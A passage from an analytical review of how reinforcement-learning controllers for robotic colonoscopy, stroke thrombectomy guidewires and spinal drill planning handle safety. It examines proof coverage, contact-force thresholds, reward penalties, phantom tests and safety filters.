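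All 300 ordinary policies broke the rule about turning upwards, a result the researchers find difficult to interpret. They suggest that views with a very bright upper part were rare during training, so the policies had few chances to learn the right response. Counting these views in the training episodes would test this explanation. If they are right, more training on the same colon models would help little, and developers would have to create such views deliberately.

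### What the three policies are proved to do

For the three policies that passed, the proof shows that the policy never selects a turn towards a side of the image that counts as very bright, whatever the exact brightness values. One of the three is the Lagrangian policy whose path lengths and success rate the researchers report, so safety did not come with worse navigation.

However, the proof concerns brightness, while the patient's safety depends on the endoscope's distance from the colon wall. Brightness can be a poor guide to distance because wet tissue reflects light towards the camera and dark fluid can cover a wall that is very close. The researchers planned to test other lighting conditions and to add fluids, polyps and colon movements to the simulation. Until someone shows that a close wall always produces a bright image, a policy can obey all four rules and still turn into a wall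 it has not detected.

As in the kidney study, the proof covers only single decisions. The four rules also apply only to turns. The capsule keeps moving at 3 mm/s whichever steering action the policy selects, and none of the rules requires it to stop. It can therefore go straight into the wall in front of it without breaking any rule, because it has not turned towards a bright side.

The study does not model perforation. The cost function measures how long the capsule touches the wall, not how hard it presses, and the simulated tissue cannot tear. A long, gentle slide along the wall can therefore receive a higher cost than a brief, forceful impact, although the impact may be much more dangerous. The three policies are safe with respect to the four properties, but they have not been proved safe for colonoscopy.

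### Human intervention during training

Later researchers mostly tried to give the policy better training and a better view of the colon, and Tan and colleagues did both. Their simulated endoscope has a bending tip like a commercial colonoscope's, and its policy receives a full colour image and a target point. The software uses Depth Anything, a neural network that estimates distances from a single image, and sets the target in the middle of the most distant region.

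The finished policy runs without help, but early in training a person watches the endoscope and, when it gets stuck, takes over from the policy with the keyboard. The reward drops by 2.5 points at the start of each takeover, and another term in the training score rewards the policy for acting as the person did.

Tan and colleagues also wrote a safety rule that overrides the policy. When the software can't detect the lumen, the endoscope stops advancing but can still bend to look around. After five seconds without a target, it retreats along its recent path at no more than 0.5 mm/s. The 2023 capsule, by contrast, has to keep moving even when the lumen is out of view.

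The researchers tested the policy in a colon model not used in training and compared it with their own version of the 2023 Lagrangian method. On their safety score, where 1 is best, ordinary PPO averaged 0.732, the Lagrangian method 0.783, the policy trained with human intervention 0.862 and a human expert 0.885. In the sigmoid colon, an S-shaped section near the rectum, collisions fell from 29 with ordinary PPO to 8.

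If the hard constraint were to avoid the wall, all eight collisions would still be violations. The score obscures this because it combines how often the tip comes within 5 mm of the wall, how often it collides, and the average force of its collisions. The average force has a weight of only 0.1, so one dangerous push among many light touches would barely change the score. The collision counts for the rectum are also inconsistent, because Tan and colleagues say their method had fewer collisions than ordinary PPO but report ten for their method and six for PPO.

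Tan and colleagues report forces, which the 2023 study did not. In the rectum, most of the new policy's collisions were at 2.0–2.8 N, compared with 3.5–5.0 N for ordinary PPO. But the simulated tissue does not deform, which they acknowledge may make the forces inaccurate. The evaluation also covers only the tip, and in a real colon the long shaft behind it presses against the wall too.

### Depth instead of brightness

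In *Reinforcement Learning for Follow-the-Leader Robotic Endoscopic Navigation via Synthetic Data*, Gao, Qian and colleagues (2026) focused on estimating distance. They adapted Depth Anything to the colon using about 16,000 images from an existing dataset and 5,000 they generated in a simulator, each paired with a map of true distances.

Gao and colleagues also noticed that if the robot steers towards the deepest visible point, the usual target, it starts to turn before it reaches the bend and runs into the inside wall. They instead sorted the distances in each image into 20 levels and aimed for the centre of the eighth, which gave the most stable steering. The robot advances, at 1 mm/s, only while the target is reasonably close to the middle of the image.

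Estimated distance is better evidence of a close wall than brightness, but it can be wrong. On a separate set of colon images, the adapted network's estimates were off by about 25% on average, and roughly a third fell outside the standard tolerance. A policy that relies on these estimates can choose the right action for the estimated distance and still hit the wall because the estimate is wrong.

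On the researchers' navigation safety score, their method reached 0.94 in a colon model with many bends, compared with 0.73 for the method of Tan and colleagues and 0.59 for the 2023 method. The published formula starts at 1 and subtracts both a collision penalty and 0.4 times the ratio of the robot's path length to the centreline length. A robot that travels the whole colon has a ratio of about 1, so it could score only about 0.6 even with no collisions. A score of 0.94 would require a path at most 15% as long as the centreline. The formula and the scores cannot both be right, so they can't be used to work out how often the robot touched the wall.

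Better perception also makes a complete proof harder. The policy of Gao and colleagues receives only four numbers describing the target's position, so verifying the policy alone might be easier than it was in 2023. But a large depth network produces those numbers, and a proof about the policy would not cover the network's mistakes. The 2023 study, by contrast, could trace a decision back to the brightness of the image itself. The newer systems probably steer better, but neither group reports verifying a policy.

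Both groups treat contact with the wall as something to avoid, but Ng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Aided Navigation of Flexible Robotic Endoscope Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to use it. In their simulation of a moving, deformable stomach, the endoscope can lean on the wall to steady itself, and the policy receives feedback on the contact force. It brought the tip to within 3 mm of its target more often than the policies they compared it with. If contact is part of the technique, the safety constraint has to limit force rather than forbid contact, and a rule about brightness cannot express such a limit.

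### Physical robots in 2026

All the results so far come from simulation. *Emerging Endorobotic and AI Technologies in Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a 2026 review, describes reinforcement learning for colonoscopy as confined to simulations, benchtop phantoms and small user studies, with no evaluation in people. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review from October 2026, finds that the evidence for robotic colonoscopy is much less mature than that for software that detects lesions in the images. Several groups tested learned controllers on physical robots in 2026, in the colon and neighbouring organs, but many of these controllers learned by imitation.

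In *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning With Edge‐Contour‐Depth Fusion*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to move a camera capsule through the stomach with a magnet outside the body. Their results show how much a policy can depend on the anatomy it was trained on. An ordinary PPO policy viewed 96.67% of the surface of the stomach model it was trained on, but only 58.48% on average in seven others. When the researchers gave the policy the positions of two anatomical landmarks, the average across all eight models was 97.3%.

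Wu and colleagues judged it infeasible to let the policy control the physical capsule directly, because the policy tolerates less than 5% noise in its inputs and interference from the magnet can shift the capsule's measured position by more than 7 mm. So the policy planned a path in a simulated copy of a pig's stomach, and a separate controller followed that path in the real organ. Over five scans, the capsule's camera found 53 of 60 markers. Engineers can inspect the whole path before anything moves, which is a safety advantage. But the researchers measured coverage and time, not contact or force, and the policy had trained on a model of the same stomach used in the test. *A Mobile Magnetic Manipulation Platform for Gastrointestinal Navigation* (2026) pairs reinforcement learning with a similar but cheaper device, in which four electromagnets on a robot arm pull a floating capsule.

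In *BiliVLA*, Lin, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a policy trained partly by reinforcement learning to control a physical endoscope in a phantom of the bile duct. The policy first learned from 10,000 labelled images and then improved through rewards for correct actions. For images in which the wall blocked the view, the correct action was always to move backwards. The endoscope completed 28 of 33 attempts, compared with 21 of 33 without the reinforcement learning stage. The policy learned to retreat from the wall, but nothing guarantees that it will. The retreat also begins only once the camera is touching the wall or very close to it, and Lin and colleagues do not report how often or how hard the endoscope touched the wall.

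*EndoRSI* combined two learned skills, steering towards a target and advancing through a channel, in a controller for inserting an endoscope into an opening in a phantom. In replays of recorded data, the controller advanced mostly when the endoscope was well aligned, as its developers intended. On the physical robot, it lunged forward in all 16 attempts, typically within 0.15 seconds of the start, which is too fast for a person to prevent. A human stopped every attempt, and the team then abandoned the controller. The recordings did not include the situations that the controller itself created, and the controller was not designed to stop on contact.

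To learn from such failures, the software selected moments shortly before an unsuccessful attempt ended and trained the next version not to advance in those situations. The first of the new policies succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts and needed five emergency stops, while the fourth succeeded in 17 of 21 and needed none. The developers changed other settings at the same time, so this training may not explain all of the improvement. Zero stops in 21 attempts is also compatible with a true emergency-stop rate of more than 10%.

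Bends are still difficult to steer through outside simulation. In *ColoACT*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a small robot that drives itself on treads through colons removed from pigs. They trained its policy to imitate 214 recorded drives, none of which took place in the test colons.

| Section of colon | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41 of 48 | 85.4% |
| Curved | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
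| One 90-degree turn | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Two bends in a row | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Three bends in a row | 3 of 10 | 30% |

If the robot had a 70% chance of getting through each bend, it would pass two in a row 49% of the time and three in a row 34% of the time, which is consistent with these small samples. A complete human colon has more bends than the longest of these sections. The robot's success rates are far below the simulated capsule's 100%, although the robots, policies and colons all differ. Hu and colleagues fitted an emergency stop button but no force sensor, so they could not determine how many of the successful attempts would have injured a patient.

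Kume, Taira and colleagues (2026), in *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)*, measured force. Their robot operates a standard colonoscope and learned by imitating an expert's insertions into a plastic training model. It completed 62 of 72 insertions in the same model without help, and a person had to step in once in each of the other ten. Seven of these interventions were in the sigmoid colon. The researchers excluded another 15 attempts because lubricant had covered the lens, although a dirty lens is common in real colonoscopies. If these attempts count as failures, the success rate drops from 86% to 71%.

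The robot's control software limits the pushing force to 20 N, whatever the networks predict. In fully automatic insertions, the robot pushed with an average force of 8.2 N, about 50% more than the expert's 5.5 N. The limit is a hard constraint on the force applied to the colonoscope as a whole, but it does not directly limit the pressure at any one point on the bowel wall, where a perforation would begin.

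## Steering guidewires towards the brain

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery that supplies part of the brain. Doctors can pull the clot out from inside the artery, a procedure called mechanical thrombectomy, but delay makes it less effective and few hospitals have specialists who can perform it. *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.4% of people admitted with a stroke in the UK receive a thrombectomy, although an estimated 15% are eligible.

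A group at King's College London trains policies to push and twist guidewires from outside the body. Unlike most of the colon studies, the group's work compares the force on the artery wall with a specific limit of 1.5 N, at which the group estimates an artery would rupture.

### How a guidewire can injure an artery

The doctor usually enters through an artery in the groin or wrist and follows the instruments on live X-ray images. A thin, flexible guidewire goes in first, and hollow tubes called catheters slide along it. A wide guide catheter goes up through the aorta, the body's main artery, and into the internal carotid artery in the neck, where it stays to support the finer instruments. The doctor then passes a much finer wire and tube, the micro-guidewire and micro-catheter, through the guide catheter to the clot, which is typically in the first part of the middle cerebral artery. Finally,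 the doctor replaces the micro-guidewire with a stent retriever, a device that catches the clot, and pulls the clot out.

A guidewire that presses too hard on the artery wall can make the artery contract or damage its lining. It can also cause a dissection, a tear within the wall, from which material can travel further into the brain and cause another blockage. At worst, the wire goes through the wall and the patient bleeds into the brain. *Toward real-time autonomous navigation* (Robertshaw, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 1% for perforation, 2% for dissection and 9% for clot material moving downstream, all from a trial in which doctors steered the wire.

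The force at the wire's tip depends on the shape of the artery as well as on how hard someone pushes. The *Clinical expert consensus document on bailout algorithms for complications*, which covers heart arteries, explains that a wire exerts more force when it meets the artery wall at nearly a right angle, and advises special care in winding arteries.

Force can also build up in a winding artery and release suddenly. *Microguidewire stiffness for microcatheter and aspiration catheter navigation in tortuous vessels* reports a bench test in which a machine pushed a micro-catheter through a model of the middle cerebral artery. At a sharp bend, the tip stuck while the machine kept pushing. The force at the machine's end rose to an average of 0.36–0.57 N, depending on the stiffness of the wire, and then the catheter and wire shot forward into the next branch. A robot that pushes slowly and steadily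 could therefore still cause a fast, uncontrolled movement at the tip.

### A policy for the last stretch

In *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels*, Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025) simulated the stage from the internal carotid artery to the middle cerebral artery. They built models of the arteries from the CT scans of 12 patients, trained policies on ten of the models and held out the other two. During training, they randomly scaled the height and width of the models by factors between 0.7 and 1.3 to add variety.

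The policy's inputs are the current and previous positions of three points near the tip of each instrument, the position of the target and its own last action. The positions are two-dimensional, as on an X-ray image. The policy receives no picture of the arteries, but a memory component lets it use the path so far to work out which branch the tip is in. Its outputs are the speeds at which the robot advances and rotates each instrument, up to 40 mm/s and 180 degrees per second. The researchers trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions during training so that the policy keeps exploring.

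In the two held-out anatomies, the best policy came within 5 mm of the target in 96% of episodes and took 7.0 seconds on average. The mean force at the tip of the micro-guidewire was 0.24 N, and the force did not exceed 1.0 N in any evaluation.

For a hard constraint, the peak force matters much more than the mean. The standard deviation of the force was 0.35 N, larger than the mean, so the tip must have pressed lightly most of the time and several times harder at some moments. A peak of 1.0 N is good evidence that these simulated runs stayed below 1.5 N. But policies trained without a force penalty also stayed within 1.0 N, so the low peak cannot be attributed to the penalty.

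The success rate may be somewhat inflated. The researchers tested each policy for 80 episodes at regular intervals during training, apparently on the same two anatomies, and reported the version that succeeded most often. Picking the best of many test results favours lucky ones. The 80 episodes also provide evidence about only two patients.

### Where the 1.5 N threshold comes from

The threshold comes from Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures*, who compared three ways for doctors to control a robot in a thrombectomy simulator. To judge the forces on the vessel wall, they started from an older experiment in which a needle 0.4 mm wide punctured a rabbit's vein at 0.15 N. They derived two limits from this figure:

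0.15 N ÷ 10 = 0.015 N, the most force they considered desirable

0.15 N × 10 = 1.5 N, their estimate of the force that would puncture a human artery

The division by ten is a safety margin. The multiplication is based on two plausible assumptions: that arteries are tougher than veins because they carry blood at higher pressure, and that human arteries are tougher than rabbit arteries. But Jackson and colleagues give no measurements to justify a factor of ten rather than three or thirty, and they did not test a human artery.

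How safe the 2025 policy looks depends on the choice of limit. Its mean force of 0.24 N is 16% of the higher limit but 16 times the lower one. It also exceeds the force needed to puncture the vein with the needle. The lower limit is probably too strict to be useful, since the doctors in the simulator exceeded it at more than 60 points on the vessel wall in an average procedure. They exceeded 0.15 N at about two points.

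*Endovascular Crossing of Chronic Total Occlusions Using an Impulse* cites an experiment in which a probe about as thick as a guidewire pierced old blockages in rabbit arteries at forces of 0.61–1.52 N. Blockages differ from artery walls, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 1.5 N is closer to the upper end of a range of puncture forces than to a cautious limit.

Truchel, Wojtas and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of the measured strength parameters*, also measured the strength of human brain arteries directly, by stretching 48 arteries from 21 dead donors lengthwise until they broke. The middle cerebral arteries withstood an average of 0.69 megapascals (MPa) on the left and 0.52 on the right, compared with about 1.6 for the anterior cerebral arteries. Megapascals measure force per unit of area, and calculating the force at a guidewire's tip from them would require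 the contact area, the angle and the thickness of the wall. The results therefore cannot be used to confirm or refute the 1.5 N threshold.

The test results suggest that using one threshold for everyone is a bad idea. The middle cerebral artery, where the policy's targets lie, was among the weaker arteries tested, and its strength varied between samples with a standard deviation of more than 60% of the mean. A threshold that is right for an average artery would be too high for many patients.

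A rupture threshold also does not account for dissection, a tear in the inner lining of an artery, which is more common than perforation and may need less force. A policy could stay below 1.5 N in every procedure and still cause a dissection. A hard constraint would need a lower limit with a safety margin, and nobody has yet made the measurements needed to set one.

### What the force penalty is worth

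Robertshaw and colleagues tried to keep forces down by adding a penalty to the reward. At every step, the policy trained with the simplest version of this reward receives:

*r* = −0.005 − 0.001 × Δ*pathlength* + 1 (on reaching the target) − 0.01 × (*F* − 0.85) (only when *F* is above 0.85 N)

Here Δ*pathlength* is the change in the distance to the target, so moving closer slightly increases the reward, and *F* is the force at the tip of the micro-guidewire. The researchers chose 0.85 N because the force never exceeded 0.80 N when a robotics engineer steered the simulated instruments with a keyboard, so the figure is based on one person's steering rather than on how much force an artery can withstand.

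An episode lasts at most 200 steps, or about 27 seconds, so each step takes about 0.135 seconds. Since every step costs 0.005, the penalty for force can be expressed as a delay:

| Force at the tip during one step | Penalty | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 N or less | 0 | None |
| 1.0 N | 0.0015 | 0.3 steps (0.04 seconds) |
| 1.5 N | 0.0065 | 1.3 steps (0.18 seconds) |
| 3.0 N | 0.0215 | 4.3 steps (0.58 seconds) |

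Pressing at the estimated rupture force for one step reduces the policy's reward as much as arriving about a fifth of a second late. Suppose the wire can either force its way round a bend with one step at 1.5 N or take a gentler path that needs two more steps. The extra steps reduce the reward by 0.010 and the force penalty reduces it by 0.0065, so training favours the forceful path.

The policy would score higher by reaching the target under constant pressure than by failing gently. A run of 7 seconds has about 52 steps. If the tip pressed at 1.5 N throughout, the policy would lose 52 × 0.0065 ≈ 0.34 to the force penalty and 52 × 0.005 = 0.26 to the time penalty. Without the small distance term, a successful run would still earn 1 − 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.40, whereas a gentle run that never reached the target would score −1.

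The penalty is therefore clearly a soft constraint. When the force reaches 1.5 N in the simulation, the wall does not tear, the episode continues, and the policy can still collect the full reward for arriving.

The penalty also applies only during training. The trained policy does not receive the force as an input, which the researchers present as an advantage because hospitals would not need a force sensor. But if the tip pressed dangerously hard in a patient, the policy could at best infer from the recorded positions that the tip had stopped moving. Stopping a push at a set force would require a separate sensor and controller.

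The researchers trained policies with and without the penalty, and with and without an extra reward for steering like the engineer. The results in the two held-out anatomies were:

| Reward during training | Success rate | Mean time when successful | Mean tip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and time | 93% | 8.1 s | 0.29 N |
| Distance and time, with force penalty | 78% | 4.5 s | 0.24 N |
| Distance, time and demonstrations | 88% | 13.6 s | 0.27 N |
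| Distance, time and demonstrations, with force penalty | 96% | 7.0 s | 0.24 N |

The penalty slightly lowered the mean force both with and without demonstrations. It cut the success rate from 93% to 78% without demonstrations (from about 74 to 62 of 80 episodes), but raised it from 88% to 96% with them. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the reward in this last case happens to balance its parts best.

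When the researchers trained and tested on the same anatomy, the penalty without demonstrations reduced success only from 100% to 97%. Success fell further only in new anatomies. The policy may have learned to avoid pushing where an unfamiliar artery required it. The difference could also come from the training run, since the researchers report one policy for each reward and the best version of the penalised policy came from half as far into training.

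The penalised policy's average time of 4.5 seconds may not make up for its failures, because the average covers only successful episodes. If the policy fails in the difficult cases, the remaining ones are easier and probably quicker. In a stroke, failing to reach the target also harms the patient, because the brain remains without blood while someone else takes over.

Another approach is to add a safety filter. In *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution*, a separate controller keeps the predicted path of the tip within a set distance of the artery's centreline and limits how sharply it curves. The controller does not limit force, and its constraints hold only as far as a simplified model of the wire predicts the wire's movements correctly.

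### World models and higher forces

In their 2026 study, Robertshaw and colleagues turned to the earlier and longer stage, from the groin to the internal carotid artery. They compared SAC with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that trains a network, called a world model, to predict what will happen after each action. TD-MPC2 uses these predictions to compare short sequences of actions before it moves the instruments.

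*World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Granados and Booth, 2025) had earlier reported success rates of 65% for the world model and 37% for SAC across ten patients' arteries, but the policies had trained on the same arteries. In the newer study, the researchers trained the policies on ten anatomies and tested them on five held-out ones. The world model succeeded in 58% of 250 episodes and SAC in 36%. All 15 anatomies used the same scan of the abdomen and lower chest, resized to fit, so the held-out ones were new only from the arch of the aorta upwards.

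The table shows the world model's results for each part of the route, including tests on a physical phantom.

| Part of the route | Success in simulation | Average peak force in simulation | Success in the phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis to the top of the descending aorta | 94% | 0.40 N | 5 of 5 |
| Aorta to the left common carotid artery | 38% | 0.60 N | 0 of 5 |
| Aorta to the right common carotid artery | 52% | 0.63 N | 3 of 5 |
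| Left common to left internal carotid artery | 38% | 0.54 N | 5 of 5 |
| Right common to right internal carotid artery | 66% | 0.57 N | 4 of 5 |
| All parts | 58% | 0.55 N | 17 of 25 |

The more successful algorithm applied slightly more force than SAC, with a mean of 0.15 N versus 0.13 N and an average peak of 0.55 N versus 0.50 N. The reward included terms for time, distance and arrival but not force, so neither algorithm was rewarded for using less force. Peak forces were lowest in the fairly straight descending aorta and higher where the wire had to enter a branch, as one would expect if the angle of contact affects force.

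Robertshaw and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because the mean force is only 10% of the 1.5 N threshold. But an artery would rupture at the moment of highest force, and the published figures do not include the highest force. The column for maximum force gives the average of the episodes' peaks. If 49 episodes peaked at 0.5 N and one peaked at 2.0 N, the average would be:

(49 × 0.5 + 2.0) ÷ 50 = 0.53 N

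The standard deviation would be 0.21 N, also similar to the study's figures. An unremarkable average could therefore hide an episode that exceeded the rupture threshold. There may have been no such episode, but to rule it out the researchers would have to publish the single largest peak or the number of episodes above 1.5 N. The 2025 study did report an overall ceiling of 1.0 N, though for a different stage of the procedure and finer instruments.

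The simulated robot can advance the instruments at no more than 40 mm/s, but the tip's top speed averaged 79 mm/s in the world model's episodes. Limiting the commanded speed of a flexible wire therefore does not limit the speed of its tip. A wire that catches on the wall and springs free, as in the bench test, would produce such a burst of speed.

### Tests in a phantom

The researchers then tested the policies on a robot and a 3D-printed phantom of one patient's arteries, using a hospital X-ray machine to locate the guidewire's tip. The world model completed 17 of 25 runs and SAC completed 15, a difference that chance could easily explain. The phantom reproduced one of the ten training anatomies, so the experiment tested transfer from simulation to hardware but not to a new patient.

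Neither algorithm reached the target in the phantom's left common carotid artery, although the world model steered the wire into the artery in two of its five attempts. The researchers had expected this task to be beyond human ability, because the artery leaves the aorta at a sharp angle and their catheter has a straight tip. A specialist confirmed that doctors would choose a different catheter. In simulation, however, the world model had succeeded in 38% of attempts on held-out anatomies. The researchers suspect that friction and the properties of the instruments differ between the simulation and the phantom. If the simulated wire can make turns that a real one cannot, the simulated contact forces may also be inaccurate.

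A related study, *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), had the same result. Its policies completed one left-sided task in 100% of simulated episodes on the training anatomy and another in at least 76%, but never completed either in the phantom. The study also used a single physical anatomy and left adding wall forces to the reward for future work.

Between them, the two algorithms in the world-model study failed in 18 of 50 phantom runs:

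| Cause of failure | SAC | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time (5 minutes) | 3 | 4 |
| Entered the wrong branch | 4 | 1 |
| Left the phantom where the aorta begins | 2 | 1 |
| Entered the left carotid artery but could not advance | 0 | 2 |
| Instrument coiled up | 1 | 0 |

Entering the wrong branch is a common and usually correctable mistake. Doctors using Jackson and colleagues' simulator did so between 0.4 and 1.5 times per procedure on average, depending on the type of controller. Leaving the phantom is more worrying because the opening is where the aorta leaves the heart, so in a patient the wire would have been heading into the heart. The researchers had not defined a forbidden zone there, so they counted these three runs only as failures and not as violations.

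They also did not measure force in the phantom, so it is unknown how hard the instruments pressed in any of the 50 runs, including the successful ones. They suggest using the robot's motor current as an indirect measure in future.

### What the simulations leave out

Real arteries stretch and move when an instrument pushes against them, but the walls in both the 2025 and 2026 simulations are rigid. Robertshaw and colleagues argue that this matters little for the last part of the route, because the upper part of the internal carotid artery is rigid and the first part of the middle cerebral artery is fairly inflexible. The simulations could even overestimate the force on the walls, since rigid walls don't yield. But the simulations also cannot show injuries from stretching. Truchel and colleagues propose that instruments should not stretch a brain artery lengthwise by more than 7%, and simulations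 with rigid walls cannot check whether an instrument exceeds this limit.

The simulated arteries contain no blood, and the collision monitor records force only at the tip of the guidewire. According to the review *Robotics in neurointerventional surgery*, a doctor's hands feel the combined forces of the blood's drag, the catheter's friction along the wall and the tip's impact. In a winding artery, a long stretch of wire and catheter lies against the wall, and pushing or pulling it drags on the wall lengthwise. Human arteries can be up to twice as strong around their circumference as along their length, as Truchel and colleagues note, so this drag acts in the weaker direction, and none of the force figures from these policies includes it.

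The simulation also gives the policy the exact position of the tip, which a real system has to find in the X-ray image. Robertshaw and colleagues trained networks to locate the tip, using images of phantoms. The best network's average error was about 0.5 mm in a camera video of a phantom, but 4.4–7.6 mm in X-ray videos of five patients, depending on how much of the instrument was hidden.

Errors of this size could matter a great deal, because the common carotid arteries have an average radius of about 4 mm and the policies count as successful within 5 mm of the target. The software could place the tip outside the artery or in a neighbouring branch, and the policy would choose its next push based on that wrong position. Training the networks on patients' images would probably reduce the error. Until then, tests that give the policy perfect positions leave out one of its main difficulties.

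These simulations end when the wire reaches its target, so they do not include the removal of the clot, when the doctor pulls the stent retriever back through the artery. Jackson and colleagues think that feedback on force may matter more at this stage than during navigation.

Other researchers often don't consider force. *Benchmarking reinforcement learning algorithms for autonomous mechanical thrombectomy* (Moosa, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2025) compares four algorithms on a simulated route to the internal carotid arteries. Success rates ranged from 24% to 68%, but the benchmark records only success, time and progress towards the target. *A Prior Knowledge-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says guidewires must navigate with little damage, but its reward for a simulated wire in the veins of the liver has no term for force or contact.

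### Arteries that stay difficult after training

A policy may fail in a held-out anatomy because the arteries are new to it or because they are difficult for any policy. In *Vascular geometry characterization for AI-based endovascular navigation*, Wu, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) ruled out the first cause by testing each policy in the arteries it had trained on. They built models of 61 patients' arteries and trained a separate SAC policy for each side of each patient's neck, 122 in all. Each policy made 20 attempts with various targets, for a total of 2,440 episodes.

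The policies had to steer a guidewire from the top of the descending aorta into the right or left common carotid artery within two minutes. They succeeded in an average of 59% of episodes on the right and 29% on the left, but the medians were 85% and 10%. On the right, the policy evidently succeeded almost every time in many patients and almost never in others. An average success rate hides this difference between patients, which a patient would most want to know about.

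Three features of the arteries help explain the differences. The arch type describes how far below the top of the aortic arch the first branch starts. In types II and III, the branch starts lower, so the wire has to pass over the top of the arch and turn back down. Tortuosity is the length of the artery divided by the straight-line distance between its ends, so a straight artery has a tortuosity of 1. A reverse curve is a stretch where the artery points back downwards, so the wire has to move away from the head for a while to reach it.

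| Feature | Change in time on the left | Change in time on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Arch type II or III instead of I | 38 s longer | 46 s longer |
| Tortuosity higher by 0.1 | 12 s longer | Not in the final model |
| Each additional reverse curve | No clear effect | 4 s longer |
| Left carotid artery shares its origin with the first branch ("bovine arch") | 30 s longer | Not in the final model |

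A failed attempt counts as 120 seconds, so these figures combine slow successes with failures. The same features mostly went with lower success rates, but the size of that effect is unclear. For arch types II and III on the right, for example, the text gives a coefficient of −0.45 and the table gives −3.23. Only nine of the 61 patients had one of these arch types, so the estimates for them are also uncertain. Reverse curves averaged only 0.09 per patient on the left, compared with 3.5 on the right, so the study could hardly have detected an effect on the left.

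Each policy was tested on the anatomy it had trained on, so unfamiliar arteries cannot explain these failures. More training might have prevented some of them. Wu and colleagues stopped training after at most one million steps, whereas the policies in the studies of held-out anatomies trained for up to ten million. These arteries were hard for a particular algorithm with limited training, and an experienced doctor might find other arteries hard.

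A developer who tests only on type I arches, which 52 of the 61 patients had, would miss the group in which the policies performed worst. The world-model study tested on five held-out anatomies, four type I and one type II, so its results for difficult arches come from a single patient.

Wu and colleagues measured success, time and progress but not force, so their study shows where navigation fails but not where it becomes dangerous. These may well be the same places, since a wire is more likely to meet the wall head-on in a winding artery. But if an attempt ran out of time, the recorded results would be the same whether the wire had drifted harmlessly in the aorta or pressed repeatedly against the wall at a branch.

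## Drilling screw paths in the spine

A surgeon who drills into a vertebra cannot see the tip of the drill or the nerves a few millimetres from it. A group at Balgrist University Hospital and ETH Zurich trained a policy to plan the drill's path from ultrasound scans. They added a second neural network as a safety filter.

In its first report on this planner, in 2023, the group wrote that the filter could "guarantee safe actions". In later tests on scans of people outside the training data, about one in eight of the paths planned by the full system was unsafe, even with the filter on.

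### The pedicle and its surroundings

Spinal fusion immobilises part of the spine. The surgeon anchors screws in neighbouring vertebrae and connects them with metal rods, as *Automated multi-objective pedicle screw planning* describes. Each screw passes through a pedicle, a short bridge of bone that joins the rear of the vertebra to its thick front part and is often less than a centimetre wide. The surgeon drills a path for each screw before inserting it.

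If the drill leaves the pedicle on the inner side, it enters the spinal canal and can injure the spinal cord, causing anything from leg weakness to complete paralysis. If it leaves on the outer side, it can damage blood vessels. If it goes too deep, it breaks through the front of the vertebra.

*Ex vivo breach detection using electrical conductivity during robotic pedicle drilling* (Perez Velasquez, Teyssere and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gertzbein-Robbins scale, the usual scale for grading screw placement. Grade A means that the screw lies entirely within the pedicle, and grade B means that it breaches the bone by less than 2 mm. Grade C covers breaches of 2 to 4 mm, grade D 4 to 6 mm, and grade E more than 6 mm. Surgeons generally accept grades A and B, so the safety constraint in this field usually allows a breach of less than 2 mm.

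### Planning from an incomplete view

Spinal robots usually follow a plan that the surgeon made on a CT scan before the operation. The software must align this scan with the patient on the operating table, a step called registration. Breathing or small movements can then shift the vertebra. Even when the registration error is low, the planned path can overlap the spinal cord, as *SafeRPlan* (2024), the journal version of the Swiss group's work, illustrates.

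Ultrasound works during the operation and involves no radiation, but bone reflects most of the sound. The scan therefore shows only the surface of the vertebra that faces the probe, often with gaps. The pedicle's inner wall and the spinal canal stay hidden, so the policy has to infer their positions from the visible surface and the anatomy in its training data.

The policy's input is a three-dimensional image in which each cell is labeled as drill, visible bone surface or empty. From this image, the policy selects the drill's next movement. The reward penalizes unsafe positions and the length of tissue the drill damages, and gives a bonus for staying close to a reference path. Training took more than five million steps, or 10 to 15 hours on one graphics card.

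The researchers prepared the policy for poor scans by corrupting the simulated ones. They removed patches of the bone surface, added false ones, shifted the height of some areas and thinned out the points. They also trained a "teacher" policy on the complete upper surface of each vertebra, then trained the final "student" policy to extract similar features from the corrupted scans.

In the planned procedure, a robot scans the back of the spine before drilling starts. A camera then tracks the drill, and the policy chooses each movement based on the drill's latest position. This corrects for drill drift, but if the vertebra moves after the scan, the policy still uses the old scan.

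### How the filter checks a drill step

The filter receives the same three-dimensional image as the policy and predicts the distance from the drill to the nearest unsafe state. The network can learn from the true distances in the simulator, where the position of every structure is known, but in a patient the filter must rely on its prediction.

Two settings, λ and *d*, determine how cautious the filter is. A typical filter of this kind accepts a step only if:

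μ − λσ ≥ *d*

Here μ is the predicted distance after the step, σ is the estimated uncertainty of that prediction, λ sets how much of the uncertainty to subtract, and *d* is the minimum clearance.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the policy's proposed action would advance the drill by 1 mm, and the network predicts that this would leave a clearance of 2 mm. Let λ be 2 and *d* be 1 mm.

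| Uncertainty, σ | Error margin, λσ | Clearance after subtracting the margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mm | 0.8 mm | 1.2 mm | Accept |
| 0.6 mm | 1.2 mm | 0.8 mm | Reject |

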